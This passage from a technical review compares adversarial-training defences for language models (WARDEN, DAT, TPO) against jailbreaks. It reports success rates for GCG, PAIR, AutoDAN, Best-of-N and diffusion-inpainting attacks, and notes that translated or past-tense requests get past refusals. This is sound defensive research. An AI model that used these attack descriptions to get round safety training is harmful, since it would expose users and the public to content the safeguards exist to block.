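Embedding distance is also a poor measure of how much a prompt has changed. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that successful attacks, even with no limit on the perturbation, barely changed the length or direction of the original embeddings. Translating a request into another language replaces nearly every token but keeps the meaning. A small embedding ball therefore leaves out many attacks that anyone could type, such as translated requests, while including attacks that can't be typed.

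### WARDEN: more weight for the hardest prompts

CAT and CAPO average the loss equally over the prompts in a batch. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace this average with a worst case over an f-divergence ball. Their method, WARDEN, applies to language models the reweighting that two of them, Birrell and Ebrahimi, had used on images in ARMOR. Each training step works as follows:

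1. Draw a batch of $B$ harmful prompts and perturb their embeddings with the existing attack.
2. Compute the loss $L_i$ on each perturbed prompt.
3. Find the weights $p_i$ that maximise the weighted loss within a relative-entropy budget.
4. Update the model on the weighted loss, plus the loss on ordinary chats if the base method uses one.

With a budget $\gamma$ and a small fixed penalty $\kappa$, the problem in step 3 is

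$$\max_p\;\sum_ip_iL_i-\kappa\sum_ip_i\log(Bp_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_ip_i\log(Bp_i)\le\gamma,\quad\sum_ip_i=1.$$

The sum $\sum_ip_i\log(Bp_i)$ is the relative entropy between the weights and equal weighting. Putting a price $\lambda$ on the budget raises the total charge per unit of relative entropy to $\lambda+\kappa$. The best weights therefore follow the Gibbs law at temperature $\lambda+\kappa$, with equal reference weights:

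$$p_i=\frac{e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}}{\sum_je^{L_j/(\lambda+\kappa)}}.$$

Suppose a batch has three prompts with losses of 1, 2 and 3, and $\gamma=\kappa=0.1$:

| Price $\lambda$ | Weights | Relative entropy | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.27, 0.33, 0.40 | 0.01 | 2.13 |
| 1.65 | 0.17, 0.30, 0.53 | 0.10 | 2.36 |
| 0.4 | 0.02, 0.12, 0.87 | 0.66 | 2.85 |

At $\lambda=5$ the weights leave most of the budget unused, and at $\lambda=0.4$ they exceed it. The best $\lambda$ is about 1.65, where the hardest prompt gets just over half the weight.

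As in ARMOR, entropy spreads weight over training examples, not over the perturbations of one input. The sum in the formula has one term per example in the batch, so WARDEN can compute the weights exactly, without sampling from a high-dimensional ball. These are the worst-case weights for that batch, but not for the whole dataset.

Zhang and colleagues set $\lambda$ in two ways. One version learns it by gradient descent from a starting value of 5, and the other solves for the best value in every batch by bisection. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 40 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. The attacks were the plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, GCG and AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The table gives the average success rate (%) of the four attacks, with the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered in brackets:

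| Model and base method | Base method | WARDEN, learned $\lambda$ | WARDEN, solved $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 (90) | 3.9 (100) | 6.3 (97.5) |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 (97.5) | 19.8 (55) | 12.1 (47.5) |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 (100) | 5.6 (95) | 5.8 (95) |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 (97.5) | 38.6 (95) | 20.6 (95) |
| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 (97.5) | 7.8 (97.5) | 6.5 (97.5) |
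| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0.0 (85) | 0.3 (97.5) | 0.1 (97.5) |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 (100) | 0.0 (65) | 4.5 (100) |

The clearest gain was on Mistral-7B with CAPO, where the success rate halved and the model still answered nearly all the harmless requests. On Zephyr-7B with CAPO, the success rate also nearly halved, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, changed by less than two points throughout. None of these tests measures the quality of longer answers, where Fu and Wang found the largest losses.

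Most of the other gains are no larger than the difference between two runs of the same baseline. The publicly released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an attack success rate of 1.3%, compared with 6.3% for the version that Zhang and colleagues trained. WARDEN with a solved $\lambda$ beat only the version they trained.

Their comparison of ways to set $\lambda$, on Mistral-7B with CAPO, also suggests that results vary a lot. Keeping $\lambda$ at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% from equal weighting, while learning it from the same starting value gave 36.9%. Yet under the printed update rule and settings, $\lambda$ could fall by only about 0.04 in CAPO's usual 360 updates. If it rose instead, the weights would have moved towards equal weighting, which also did worse than learning $\lambda$. Reweighting alone is therefore unlikely to explain the 17-point difference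 between fixed and learned $\lambda$.

The tests also leave out attacks in which another language model rewrites the request. *MixAT* (2025), which trains on embedding perturbations of reworded requests, reports that on Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded against CAT on 7.5% of requests, while PAIR, in which an attacking model repeatedly revises the prompt, succeeded on 70%. WARDEN also lowered the success rate of attacks on MixAT, from 1.3% to zero on Zephyr-7B and from 3.1% to 1.3% on Llama-3-8B, but those tests didn't include rewriting attacks either.

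### Sampling the missing prompts

Reweighting cannot help with a kind of prompt that the training data don't contain. In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main weakness of existing methods. A model may resist an optimised string of tokens and still comply when someone puts the same request in the past tense or translates it. Natural prompts like these tend to work on many models.

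Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), generates such prompts with a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it produces a response from a prompt. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so it can also produce a prompt from a response. DAT works as follows:

1. Fix the opening of a harmful response and let the diffusion model fill in 1,000 prompts that could have led to it.
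2. Try each prompt on the model being trained, score how harmful the output is, and keep the 16 most effective prompts.
3. Perturb the embeddings of these prompts as in CAT, and train the model to refuse.
4. Penalise changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary chats.

With about 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, this gives 1,600 training prompts.

The tests used 100 requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly garbled copies of a request, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a request as broken if at least one attack succeeds, including 1,000 attempts with the plain request. The last column is the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B:

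| Training method | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

DAT more than halved the "any attack" rate of the best earlier method. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate was 18%, compared with 75% for MixAT. However, the share of harmless requests answered on that model fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. MMLU scores hardly changed on Llama-3-8B and fell by 1.6 points on Qwen2.5-14B.

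Nearly all of the improvement is against the inpainting attack, which generates prompts the same way as DAT's training data. The test requests were new, so DAT did learn something general about diffusion-generated prompts. Against GCG, however, DAT did slightly worse than CAT on Llama-3-8B. None of the attacks translates requests or puts them in the past tense, so the results don't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

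Both the number and the choice of training prompts affect robustness. Raising the number of prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut the success rate of inpainting attacks from 54% to 22%. Training on the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective gave a success rate of 61%. Training on the diffusion prompts alone, without the embedding perturbations, left the model vulnerable to Best-of-N attacks.

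Hu and colleagues also prove that the average loss under attack on generated prompts differs from that on natural harmful prompts by at most $2M\eta$. Here the loss lies between $-M$ and $M$, and $\eta$ is the average total variation distance between the two prompt distributions, which is the largest difference between them in the probability of any set of prompts. The bound is of little use in practice, because Hu and colleagues do not measure $\eta$, and it can easily be close to 1 for long texts, which makes $2M\eta$ about as large as the loss's whole range. DAT also trains on a filtered sample of the generated prompts, whereas the theorem is about the unfiltered distribution.

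Success rates from different papers are hard to compare. GCG succeeded against the undefended Llama-3-8B on 10% of requests in the WARDEN tests, 39% in the DAT tests and 47.5% in the MixAT tests.

Neither the WARDEN paper nor the DAT paper reports how much compute a single training run takes. WARDEN adds only a few exponentials and a one-dimensional search to each update, so it should need about as much compute as its base method. *MixAT* reports that CAT training for Llama-3-8B takes about seven hours on three A100 processors and costs $32. Zhang and colleagues used at least 1,162 GPU hours for all their experiments. DAT needs extra compute to generate about 100,000 candidate prompts, run the model on each and score the outputs.

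### Which part of the DRO argument carries over

The duality behind WARDEN's weights carries over unchanged, because relative entropy doesn't depend on distances between inputs.

The link between attacks and transport balls is much weaker. In principle, embedding distance can serve as the transport cost, and WARDEN's objective then resembles ARMOR's combination of movement and reweighting. But WARDEN's attack maximises only the probability of the harmful response, while the training loss also depends on the probability of the refusal, so even a perfect attack might not find the highest loss in the ball. More importantly, a translated or reworded request usually lies outside the ball, so a low worst-case loss inside it does not guarantee a low loss on such requests.

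DAT reaches new prompts by replacing the training distribution with a broader one, and then attacks each sample. It doesn't maximise over an ambiguity set of distributions. The attack radius is $10^7$, so in practice only the step size and the number of steps limit the perturbation, and there is no meaningful budget $\rho$ or radius $r$ on which to base a guarantee.

### Transport costs on text

Several recent methods define a transport cost for language-model data, mostly for learning human preferences. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that such a cost may not reflect what people consider similar.

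The transport cost can be defined on rewards or embeddings instead of the text itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures the distance between the rewards that responses receive. *OTROPE* (2026) compares embeddings of whole prompt–response pairs, but it uses the transport plan to evaluate models rather than train them.

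The closest match to the framework is a method by Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people prefer one to the other. For a prompt embedding $h$, the transport cost is

$$c=\begin{cases}\tfrac12\|h-h'\|^2&\text{if the two responses stay the same},\\\infty&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

This is the label-preserving cost of Sinha and colleagues, with responses in place of labels. Training also follows their method, using a fixed transport penalty and gradient ascent on each prompt's embedding. TPO adds worst-case weights for groups of examples and allows for a fraction of the preference labels being wrong.

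In practice, Jian and Yang also limit each perturbation to $\|h-h'\|^2\le2\rho$, so no prompt can use more than the average budget $\rho$. This removes much of the distributional attacker's advantage, leaving a pointwise attacker with radius $\sqrt{2\rho}$ and an extra penalty on movement.

In a test on a model with half a billion parameters, using prompts with some words replaced by synonyms, TPO ranked the preferred response higher 85.5% of the time, compared with 83.2% for DPO. In the worst-performing group of examples, TPO scored 82.6% and DPO 77.0%. An older method from *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) scored 85.1% overall and 82.2% in the worst group without computing any attacks. It approximates the Wasserstein worst case by penalising the size of the loss gradient, the same first-order estimate that W-PGD uses for images. Explicit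 embedding attacks therefore added little in this test, and replacing words with synonyms is a much milder change than a jailbreak.
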